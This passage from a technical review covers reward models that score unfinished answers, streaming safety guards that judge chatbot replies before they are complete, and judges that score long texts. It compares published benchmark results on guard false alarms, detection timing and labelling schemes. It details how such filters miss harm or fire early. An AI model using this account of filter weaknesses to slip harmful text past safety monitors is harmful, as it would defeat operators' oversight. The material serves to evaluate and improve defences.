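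A lemma in the 2024 paper states what the inherited labels should teach the model. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, for any prefixes p and q of answers to the same prompt,

σ(r(x, p) − r(x, q)) = P(an answer beginning with p beats an answer beginning with q).

If answers that begin "Never do this" beat answers that begin "Hackers usually start by" in 90% of comparisons, the first prefix should score about 2.2 points higher, because σ(2.2) is 0.9. The scores are no longer arbitrary, because they now depend on how answers with these beginnings fared in the training data.

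Four of the same researchers objected to their own method a year later, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A real preference dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of each prefix, so the prefix's score depends on which continuations were collected. In their example of three comparisons, the best answer, which begins with p, beats a decent answer that begins with q, and the decent answer beats two poor answers that begin with p. Answers beginning with p win only one of the three comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer q, although only p leads to the best answer.

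Most long prefixes occur only once in a dataset, so the reward model gets one label for each and must estimate the labels of other possible completions from similar texts. Prefix training therefore also relies on the network generalizing smoothly. Its advantage is that the network is trained on unfinished texts.

The two papers compare the methods directly. In the table below, "complete answers" is ARGS and "prefixes" is the method from 2024. The translation figures are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. The other figures are the average rewards, with standard errors, that a separate reward model gave to the finished texts. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

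| Task and year | No guidance | Trained on complete answers | Trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2024 | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.36 ± 0.20 |
| Varied instructions, 2024 | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Translation, 2024 | 31.7 ± 3.6 | 29.4 ± 3.4 | 33.2 ± 3.5 |
| Summaries, 2025 | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 1.56 ± 0.19 |
| Dialogue, 2025 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 1.63 ± 0.17 |

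Prefix training leads in every row, but by varying amounts. The lead is large in the 2024 summaries, where GPT-4 preferred the prefix-trained method's in 73% of comparisons. Some of that lead comes from how the methods chose tokens. ARGS always took the highest-scoring token, while the prefix-trained method drew tokens at random according to their new probabilities. When the prefix-trained method also took the highest-scoring token, its reward fell from 2.36 to 2.06. The method also needed many prefixes. Its average reward was only 1.64 with as many prefixes as there were complete answers in the dataset, and 2.32 with one and a half times as many.

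In the 2025 tests, the lead is smaller than its standard error. The 2025 reward model for summaries started out as a left-to-right language model, trained to predict the next token after every prefix, while the 2024 one was built on DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions. This earlier training on prefixes may have made extra training on unfinished text less useful, which could explain the small lead, but neither paper tests this.

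The table also suggests that prefix scores aren't arbitrary, because guidance by a reward model trained on complete answers raised the average reward in four of the five rows. In the translation test, it made the output worse than no guidance, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The 2025 paper also tested the segment method of Li and colleagues, which uses an ordinary reward model. That method scored 1.73 on summaries and 1.92 on dialogue, higher than the prefix-trained method on both. For someone who already has a reward model for complete answers, choosing better places to apply it may work as well as retraining it.

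### Three meanings of a prefix score

These methods also differ in what the score of a prefix is meant to measure. It could be the quality of the text if it ended there. It could be the expected quality of the finished text, averaged over the ways the language model might continue. Or it could be the quality of the finished text with the best possible continuation.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Prefix A is "Blot it with cold water. The strongest remover for what is left is". Half the time, the language model continues with a suitable product, and the finished answer is worth 6. Otherwise it recommends chlorine bleach, which ruins wool, and the answer is worth −6. Prefix B is "Before you put anything on wool,". It always leads to a cautious answer worth 4. The final values 6, −6 and 4 come from a proof in the 2025 paper, but the values for the quality of the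 text so far are invented.

| Meaning | Prefix A | Prefix B | Better prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality so far | 3 (one useful tip) | 0 (nothing yet) | A |
| Expected quality | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0 | 4 | B |
| Best reachable quality | 6 | 4 | A |

The expected quality depends on which language model writes the rest of the answer. If a better model chose the suitable product more than five times in six, A would have the higher expected quality too, and the best reachable quality would still be 6.

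An ordinary reward model's score for an unfinished answer seems to be at least partly a measure of quality so far. Li and colleagues suggest that, at the ends of their segments, the score approximates the expected quality of the finished answer. This can't be quite right, because they also found that longer prefixes get higher scores on average. Some answers turn out better than expected and others worse, but over many answers the average forecast of the final score should be the same at every length. The scores can still be useful for comparing prefixes of equal length, and Li and colleagues allow for this rise by requiring a higher score as the text grows.

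A prefix-trained reward model instead learns how often answers with a given beginning win. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer beginning with A beats one beginning with B about 44% of the time. The heavy penalty for the bleach hardly affects this rate, because an answer can't do worse than lose. The example also exposes a gap in the lemma. If a third prefix, C, always leads to an answer worth 0, then B should score 4 points more than C, A should score the same as C because it beats C half the time, and B should score only 0.24 points more than A. No three scores satisfy all of these conditions. The lemma holds only if preferences between prefixes also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which they need not do even when preferences between complete answers do.

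In 2025, Rashid and colleagues chose the best reachable quality. They argue that the score shouldn't depend on the language model, because the language model is the thing they want to improve. Their new reward model trains on complete answers in the usual way and also learns to give each prefix the score of its best one-token extension:

V(x, y₁:ᵢ) = max over the next token v of V(x, y₁:ᵢ, v).

Applying this repeatedly carries the score of the best complete answer back to its first word. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix will outscore one that leads to the best answer. The method reached 2.05 on summaries and 1.80 on dialogue, better than prefix training in both tests. It was also about six times as fast, because it scores all possible next tokens in one reading of the text.

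Scoring an unfinished answer by the best quality it could still reach also has a weakness. Nearly any bad opening can be followed by a continuation that admits the mistake and then answers well, so openings may differ little on this measure. It matters whether the language model will actually write that continuation, which depends on how strongly the reward model guides it.

The usual mathematical target for guided generation makes this precise. It multiplies the language model's probability of each complete answer by exp(β · r), so that better answers become more likely. To reproduce this target one token at a time, the score of a prefix p in the decoding formula has to be

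V(x, p) = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r(x, y))],

where the average is over the language model's own complete answers y that begin with p. When β is small, this is close to the expected quality, and when β is large, it approaches the best reachable quality. In the example, B always has a value of 4. A has a value of 1.7 when β is 0.1, and 5.3 when β is 1. So weak guidance should prefer B and strong guidance should prefer A.

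Nobody can compute this average exactly for real answers, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their prefix-trained method doesn't reproduce the target either. It behaves as if each prefix length had a separate target.

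## Safety filters that must decide before the answer is complete

A safety filter that misjudges an unfinished answer can cut off a harmless answer in mid-sentence or let the user read a dangerous one. The same error in a reward model usually makes the finished answer somewhat worse.

Most guard models were trained on labels for complete replies, but chatbots show a reply as they generate it. An operator who checks only complete replies must either make the user wait or check each reply after the user has read it. To avoid both, the operator can run the guard every few words on the request and the prefix of the reply generated so far, and have the software stop the reply if the guard classifies it as unsafe.

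Any guard sometimes flags harmless text or misses harmful text. Deciding early adds two errors, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own guard. The guard can stop a reply that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful reply only after the user has seen the harmful part. Waiting for more text makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

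### Good on full responses, poor on prefixes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured how often existing guards make the first error. They cut each response into short chunks, gave the guard one more chunk at a time, and counted a false alarm if it flagged a safe response at any point. Their five test sets include one of their own, StreamSafe, which has 683 safe and 517 unsafe responses. Many of these include the reasoning the language model wrote before its answer. The F1 scores below are multiplied by 100.

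| Guard, tested on StreamSafe | F1 on full responses | Safe responses flagged at some prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 (8B) | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with a prompt | 95.8 | 7.4% |
| SentGuard (4B) | 98.7 | about 4.8% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen is the version of Qwen3Guard trained on complete texts. Its F1 of 95.3 means that it wrongly flagged at most 51 safe responses (7.5%) when it scored the complete text. So it must have flagged at least about 38% of the safe responses at an early prefix and then classified the complete text as safe. In live use, this correction would come too late because the software would already have stopped the reply.

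The 45% figure has two causes. First, some prefixes are ambiguous. A language model that reasons about a request for a poison may restate the request and list what the poison needs before it decides to refuse. Second, the guard checks each response once per chunk, or 16 times on average. If each check independently had a 3.7% chance of a false alarm, 45% of safe responses would set off at least one. A 3.7% false-alarm rate is consistent with the guard's F1 on complete responses, so the 45% figure isn't proof that the guard judges any single prefix worse than a complete response.

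Ambiguity probably causes more of the false alarms than repeated checking does. Neighboring prefixes share most of their text, so the checks are far from independent. The unsafe responses in another test set, WildGuardTest, are more than twice as long as those in StreamSafe, yet Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged only 7.9% of WildGuardTest's safe responses at some prefix. If repeated checks were the main problem, longer responses should have produced more false alarms, unless the safe responses in WildGuardTest are mostly short refusals. Checking one random prefix per response would separate the two causes, since the guard would have only one chance to flag each response.

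GPT-5.5 avoided most of these false alarms but was slower to flag harmful responses. After two chunks, it had flagged 31% of them, compared with 52% for Qwen3Guard-Gen.

### What SentGuard gains from training on prefixes

Yu and colleagues trained their own guard, SentGuard, on both complete responses and prefixes. For an unsafe response, they labeled prefixes safe if they ended before the first harmful chunk and unsafe otherwise. For a safe response, they used one early prefix and the complete text, and labeled both safe.

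Across the five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks and 7.4% of safe responses at any point. The paper calls the chunks sentences, but the software also cuts at commas, so a chunk is only about ten tokens long.

SentGuard had the fewest false alarms only on StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built in the same way as its training data. On each of the other four test sets, some rival flagged fewer safe responses:

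| Test set | SentGuard | Guard with the fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | LlamaGuard4, 6.4% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10.5% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4.0% |

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 89% of unsafe responses within two chunks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 53%. SentGuard also has the highest average F1 on complete responses, at 88.7, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. If StreamSafe is excluded from the average, Qwen3Guard-Gen scores higher, at 86.8 to SentGuard's 86.2.

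The detection figures don't account for where the harm begins. A flag on the first chunk counts as a success even if the response turns harmful only in the fifth, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

The evidence for training on prefixes has the same problem. Adding them raised detection within two chunks on WildGuardTest from 61% to 89%. Yu and colleagues argue that the guard didn't merely become quicker to flag everything, because the gains persist at later chunks, but a guard that flags more freely would show those gains too. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates with and without the prefixes, which would settle the matter.

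### Four ways to label a prefix

Anyone who trains a guard on prefixes must decide how to label each prefix. Suppose a user complains about a neighbor's dog, and the chatbot gives the reply below, shown in three parts. The forecasts are invented.

| Text so far | Inherited label | Onset label | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant barking is stressful." | unsafe | safe | 0.1 |
| "… Most dogs love sausage," | unsafe | safe | 0.6 |
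| "… so hide rat poison in one." | unsafe | unsafe | 1.0 |

When the opening of an unsafe response inherits the label of the complete response, it is marked unsafe even if it is harmless. Plentiful data partly corrects this, as it does for reward models. According to Lenin and colleagues, Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its own models, on labels inherited this way.

Onset labels instead mark the point where the response first becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team located it automatically to train Qwen3Guard-Stream:

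1. Cut an unsafe response after each of its tokens.
2. Have several language models continue each prefix, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge the completed responses.
3. Keep the prefixes for which at least 85% of these responses are unsafe or controversial.
4. Ask a larger language model whether each remaining prefix is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
5. Take the first prefix that fails both tests as the onset. Label all earlier tokens safe, and give the others the response's label.

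The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. They added the fourth step because some language models produce harmful continuations regardless of the prefix, so sampling alone could place the onset too early. In the example, models prone to dark jokes might add poison to the sausage nearly every time, but the text up to "sausage" is still harmless.

Developers can also build the onset of harm into the training data. For part of HaloGuard's data, Lenin and colleagues generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. The join may be easier for a guard to detect than the point where a real reply becomes harmful.

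Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, drop the onset and forecast harm instead. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict

V(x, p) = E[h(x, p + c)],

where x is the request, p the prefix, c a possible continuation and h the harmfulness of the completed response, from 0 to 1. They estimate the average from 16 continuations, four each from four language models, and let Qwen3Guard-Gen score them. An inherited label is a crude version of this forecast, since it uses only the one continuation that happens to be in the data.

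An onset label marks whether the text so far is already harmful, while a forecast estimates whether the finished answer will be. Similarly, a reward model can score an answer's quality so far or its expected quality when finished. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so an onset guard should let it pass, while a forecasting guard should stop it if most continuations are harmful. Whether stopping there is an error depends on what the operator wants the guard to do.

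A forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations and how their scores are combined. In Kavumba and colleagues' timing test, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time when a small Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. The chatbot that the guard eventually protects may be more or less cautious than either model. Training on the worst of the 16 continuations' scores instead of their average raised on-time detection from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on harmless replies to alarming-sounding requests from 4.5% to 6.8%.

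### Does the alarm go off at the right moment?

The Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe responses. It chose sentences because people rarely agree on the exact token. In 86.0% of the responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues reused these responses and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence:

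| Guard (8B) | On time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

This is weak evidence of good timing, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, according to a footnote in the same paper. A filter that flagged every reply at its first word would always be on time, and would hit the marked sentence more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. The test contains no safe responses, so such a filter would produce no false positives on it. On a separate set of harmless replies, StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream had almost the same false-positive rate, so StreamGuard at least didn't gain its lead by flagging everything.

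In a finer test for *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard trained on token labels tended to raise an alarm before the first marked token. This is consistent with the Qwen team's 86%, because an alarm on the second word and harm on the twelfth can fall in the same sentence. But *NExT-Guard* promotes a rival guard, and the sample contains only responses in which the harm is easy to locate.

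An early alarm may mean that a guard detects harm quickly or that it flags responses before there is enough evidence. When a streaming guard in *PGuard* (2026) detected an unsafe response, it did so within the first tenth of the response 86.3% of the time. That blocks a lot of harmful text if the harm had already appeared, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it had.

### A guard that judged the prompt

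HaloGuard 2.0 shows how a guard can learn to flag a reply without evidence from the reply itself. In the first phase of training, Lenin and colleagues used 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. They labeled tokens safe until the harm began and unsafe from then on. But only 2.2% of the unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm, because language models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering at once. In the other 97.8%, every token was labeled unsafe, just as it would have been if it had inherited the label of the whole response.

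The guard therefore had to label most of these responses unsafe from the first token, when only the prompt offered a clue. To test whether it had learned to rely on the prompt, the team built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard that relies on the response should flag only the harmful one.

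The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged the harmful reply, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm. The identical verdicts and early alarms are evidence that the guard wasn't reading the replies. Lenin and colleagues also take the fact that it never flagged only the safe reply as a sign of this, but that is weaker evidence because a perfect guard would never do so either. The team found the same pattern on public test sets, where 37.4% of false alarms from an intermediate version of the guard came within the first three tokens of the reply.

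A filter can reasonably use the prompt, because "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmful after one request and harmless after another. But it relies too heavily on the prompt if it gives a refusal and a recipe the same verdict because they answer the same request.

Adding more safe examples did not fix the problem. When the team relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding similar unsafe ones, the guard's false-positive rate halved, but the share of harm it caught fell by 17 percentage points. It had apparently learned to treat whole topics as safe. The team then tried training on pairs in which different language models wrote the safe and unsafe replies. The share of test pairs handled correctly rose to 88%, but average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The team attributes part of this gap to the guard recognizing which model had written a reply.

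For the final version, one language model wrote both responses in each pair, and about half of the unsafe responses began with safe text. The team trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 such responses, then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

This probably overstates the gain on new text. The team designed the corrective examples partly from the guard's errors on the same six test sets, although it kept the sets' responses out of training. It also tuned the alarm thresholds on those sets. Tuning them on one half of each set and testing on the other still gave 83.3, but that checks only the thresholds. On WildGuardTest, the guard missed more unsafe responses after the repair (30.1%) than before (28.7%).

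Averaging the two models also undid part of the repair. In an earlier round, the copy trained on pairs caught 72.6% of the harm that began partway through a reply, while the averaged model caught only 47.6%. The averaged model had the higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3), so an operator choosing by F1 would have picked the model that was worse at catching such harm.

### Checking an alarm before acting on it

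An operator can add a second check after each alarm instead of retraining the guard. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When the model flags a token, a second version of it predicts in outline how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply and classifies it separately. The software stops the reply only if both versions classify it as unsafe. This should help with a reply that contains the words "how to overdose" but then explains how to prevent one.

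Adding a second check cut the average rate of wrongly blocked harmless replies across four test sets from 28.4% to 7.2% when GPT-4o wrote the replies, and from 19.4% to 9.4% when DeepSeek-R1 did. The check can only reduce the number of blocked replies, so it could also have let more attacks through. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 12.5%, a small increase compared with the drop in false blocks.

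Predicting the rest of the reply may not be the main reason the second check helps. A Qwen3Guard-Gen model of the same size wrongly blocked 17.1% of the harmless replies, even though it read them in full and had nothing to predict. The explicit reasoning probably helps as well, but Wang and colleagues removed both the prediction and the reasoning when they switched off the second check, so their test doesn't separate the two effects. The chatbot also keeps writing while the second check runs, so the user may read more of a harmful reply before it stops, unless the operator holds some text back.

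### Tokens, sentences or the full response

The choice of when to decide affects how long users wait, how much harmful text they see and how much computing the guard needs. Take a reply of 160 tokens from a chatbot that writes 40 tokens a second, with SentGuard's 36 milliseconds per check:

| Decision after | First words appear after | Harmful text the user may see | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full response, text held back | about 4 seconds | none, if the guard catches it | 1 |
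| The full response, text shown at once | almost immediately | all of it | 1 |
| Each chunk of ten tokens, one chunk held back | about 0.3 seconds | none, if the guard catches it in time | 16 |
| Each token, text shown at once | almost immediately | from the onset to the alarm | 160 |

SentGuard checks one chunk while the chatbot writes the next, so most of the checks add no waiting time. If the chatbot writes at most 160 tokens a second, the 16 checks delay the end of the reply by 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 if the chatbot pauses for each one. The computer still has to run all 16, and if the guard rereads the reply from the beginning each time, it reads 1,360 tokens in total instead of 160.

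Token guards avoid rereading the reply by keeping their internal state and reading only the new token. HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply when it monitors 64 replies at once. In the Qwen team's comparison, the processing time of its token guard grew roughly in proportion to the length of the reply, while that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reread the text every 32 tokens, grew much faster. Stopping harmful replies early also saves the chatbot computation. SentGuard needed between 5% and 27% of an unsafe response before stopping it, depending on the test set.

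A guard that scores every token has many chances to react to a brief spike in the score, so Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row. HaloGuard also requires two tokens in a row when the scores are moderate, but it flags a single token with a very high score because a harmful reply can be very short. A version of HaloGuard for 17 languages requires three high scores in a row, so it can't flag a reply of one or two tokens.

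Yu and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token guard, had fewer false alarms than SentGuard on two test sets, and the researchers consulted every guard only at the ends of chunks. The Qwen team found that Qwen3Guard-Stream scored about two F1 points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen did on complete responses. That is a modest loss for deciding early, but F1 doesn't measure timing.

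### Why full-response F1 is not enough

The clearest evidence comes from a guard that reads the chatbot's internal states. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, measured both of the F1 scores that Wei and colleagues report, at the last token and with a flag at any token, for several detectors. They also trained their own detector, Kelp, in two ways. The simpler way rewards a correct verdict at the end. The other also teaches the detector to call the first ten tokens harmless, to change its verdict rarely and not to return to "safe" after "unsafe". On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the results were:

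| Detector | F1 at the last token | F1 if any token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp, simpler training | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| Kelp, full training | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| T5 | 0.711 | 0.410 |
| ShieldHead | 0.585 | 0.331 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.481 | 0.560 |

The two versions of Kelp are practically equal on complete responses, but only one is fit to interrupt a reply. T5 also goes from well ahead of LlamaGuard3 when only the last token is scored to well behind it when a flag at any token counts. LlamaGuard3 improves because its check at the last token misses much of the harm, and the extra checks give it more chances to detect it.

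F1 can make a useless detector look mediocre, even when it counts every token. On one of the paper's two test sets with images, three detectors all scored 0.710, and on the other all three scored 0.746. They almost certainly flagged nearly every response, which would put their false-positive rates close to 100%. If 55% of the responses are harmful, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.71.

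Adding the false-positive rate still doesn't account for timing. A guard that stops a harmful reply 40 tokens before the harm, because of the prompt, gets full credit on both measures. Such a guard loses points only if the test set contains both harmful replies with long harmless openings and safe replies to the same prompts.

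## Judges trained on short texts and given long ones

A judge can be given far more text than it was trained to score, such as when a model trained on single sentences scores an article, or a monitor reads a whole day of an AI agent's work in one pass. Judges often miss errors in a long text that they would find in a short one. How many they miss varies a lot between judges, and the same drop in accuracy can have several causes.

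### Sentence models given whole articles

Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Most of their training examples are pairs of single sentences. Around 2020, researchers tried using them to detect summaries that misreport an article, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. One attempt was 52% accurate, when guessing would give 50%.

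Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, attributed the failure to the size of the texts. In their example, a document has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which has no support in the document. An NLI model that read both texts whole gave a 91% probability that the summary followed from the document. The team then ran the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence:

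| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method keeps the highest score in each column, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the document, and averages the results:

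score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ,

where Eᵢⱼ is the probability that summary sentence j follows from document sentence i, and N is the number of summary sentences. Here the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67, and the third column shows which sentence is at fault.

Laban and colleagues tried this with pieces of different sizes on six sets of summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. MNLI and VitaminC are the datasets used to train the two NLI models.

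| Document cut into | Summary cut into | MNLI only | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cut | Not cut | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not cut | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Pairs of sentences | Not cut | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Sentences | Not cut | 58.7% | 68.4% |

For the first model, cutting both texts into smaller pieces raised accuracy from 56.4% to 71.2%. A second version of the method, which feeds all the scores in a column into a small learned formula instead of keeping only the highest, raised it to 73.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the smaller pieces, and a little from better aggregation.

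The second model scored 72.1% on whole texts, and cutting them into smaller pieces added at most one point without the learned formula and 2.6 points with it. The mismatch in units hurt the first model badly but had only a mild effect on the second, which was similar but had more varied training data. The length of a judge's training examples therefore isn't enough to predict how well it will score longer texts.

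The last two rows show the effect of splitting the document into smaller pieces than the summary. Keeping the highest score means looking for one piece of the document that supports an entire piece of the summary, and a three-sentence summary rarely follows from a single sentence. Cutting both texts into sentences can cause the same problem. If an article reports the mayor's resignation in one sentence and her deputy's in the next, neither sentence alone supports "The mayor and her deputy have both resigned."

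### How newer fact checkers divide the text

Later checkers still tend to score a summary sentence by sentence, but they compare each sentence with a longer passage. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use this procedure:

1. For each summary sentence, find the most similar sentences in the document.
2. Add the neighboring sentences on both sides of each one, to make a passage.
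3. Score the summary sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
4. Average over the summary.

One study tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. It rewrote the summaries without changing the facts, which should leave the scores unchanged, but no checker was stable throughout. Longer passages made most of them steadier. All became less reliable on sentences that resemble many parts of the document, such as one that condenses a whole chapter, because no single passage contains all the evidence for them. Steady scores are only a minimum requirement, since a checker that gave every summary the same score would pass this test.

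The best passage length seems to be well above one sentence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written research, tried passages of 1 to 20 sentences on a fact-checking dataset. Accuracy was low with fewer than five sentences, peaked at 94.3% with 15 and then dipped slightly. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) splits documents according to their structure, because a split in the wrong place can separate a sentence from the section that explains it.

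Some recent systems do well without cutting up the text. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a fact checker that gave a language model up to 60,000 characters of sources in a single call and beat a baseline that handled the sources sentence by sentence. The paper mainly credits the larger context, though the language model was also very recent. However, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy tended to fall as the context grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The two findings are compatible because the longer context in the first study probably contained evidence that the baseline had lost, while the added text in the second only surrounded evidence that was already there.

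Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a large gain for their company's checker, which splits each claim into parts and gives the parts to several models. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 67.1% and 65.8% for two of its models when each read the article and summary whole. The checker also uses a third, more powerful model. That model also read everything whole on a sample of claims, and the reported averages imply that it scored only about two points below the full checker on these articles. Most of the gain may therefore come from the third model rather than from the splitting. On claims from Wikipedia, the checker scored 3.9 points lower than one of its own models alone.

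### The same translations in pieces of three lengths

Long texts usually differ from short ones in subject and difficulty, so lower accuracy on them doesn't prove that length is the cause. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in earlier tests. The judges did worse on longer scientific surveys and chains of reasoning, but not on longer creative writing.

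Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, avoided this problem by having language models judge the same translations in pieces of three sizes. The pieces averaged 103 tokens (one or a few sentences), 507 tokens (a document) and 2,713 tokens (five random documents joined together), counting both source and translation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to list every translation error with its severity, then added up the severities to get a score. They compared the lists with errors that human annotators had marked, and checked how often the scores put two translation systems in the same order as the annotators did.

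The judges listed fewer errors in total when the same text was given to them in longer pieces. If length made no difference, a judge would list as many errors in a document as in all its segments together. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also ranked translation systems less accurately as the pieces grew.

Domhan and Zhu suspect that the length of the judge's answer matters. Claude's list of errors averaged about 300 tokens when it judged a document in one go, but its lists came to about 1,000 tokens in total when it judged the same document in segments. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of the replies were shorter than 516 tokens. A language model used to replies of that length may stop listing errors before it has covered the whole document.

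A result from another task fits this explanation. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a language model matched classical texts with their English translations and had to reproduce the whole translation in its answer. It recovered 71.5% of the material when given whole documents and more than 93% when given chunks of about 850 words. But chunking shortened both the input and the answer, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

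Showing the judges longer examples barely helped. The standard prompt contains three worked examples, each a single segment. Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples about as long as the text under review, to show the judges how long a full list of errors should be. The judges listed only slightly more errors, and the rankings still got worse with length. One possible reason is that the longer examples also make the input much longer, since five examples of 2,713 tokens add more than 13,000 tokens to the prompt.

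Focus-sentence prompting worked better. The judge still reads the whole source and translation, but it lists the errors in only one sentence of the translation at a time, so each answer can be short. The number of errors it listed varied much less across the three lengths, and on long texts its lists overlapped more with the human annotations. The judge has to process the document once for each sentence, although software can store and reuse most of that work.

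Fine-tuning also worked. Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 examples of all three lengths, only 1,305 of them in the longest group, and its error counts and rankings became stable. On the shorter pieces, the fine-tuned model listed fewer errors than the other methods and still ranked the systems well, so a long list of errors isn't valuable in itself. Domhan and Zhu prefer fine-tuning when it is feasible, because focus-sentence prompting checks a translation one sentence at a time and can't penalize it for leaving out an entire sentence.

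The human labels limit what this experiment can show. The annotators marked errors segment by segment, and Domhan and Zhu combined those marks to make the reference for each document. An error that belongs to no single segment is therefore unmarked, and a judge that flagged it would get no credit and might be penalized for a false alarm. Such errors occur. For example, raters of whole articles could see an app's name change from one sentence to the next. The longest pieces also join unrelated documents, so the extra text provides no useful context. A judge that understood documents well could get the same result as one that read each sentence in isolation.

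### Scoring a book one sentence at a time

Many translation metrics, which are smaller models trained to predict human ratings, can't process long texts. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that the metric COMET accepts 512 tokens each for the source, the translation and a reference translation, while MetricX accepts 1,536 for all three together. Even when the team removed one or two sentences from translations that fit within the limit, MetricX's scores did not reliably reflect the omission.

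The SEGALE method keeps the scoring unit that existing metrics were built for. It cuts the source and the translation into sentences, matches them by meaning and scores each match with one of those metrics. A sentence without a match gets the worst possible score, and the document's score is the average of these scores.

In one test, the team deleted 10% of the translated sentences. COMET's scores then correlated with human judgments at 0.349 with SEGALE, 0.352 with perfect matching and 0.218 with an older matching method. The test somewhat favors SEGALE, because the team also gave each deleted sentence the worst score in the human reference. SEGALE also missed many of the gaps, leaving 5.8% of sentences unmatched instead of the correct 10%.

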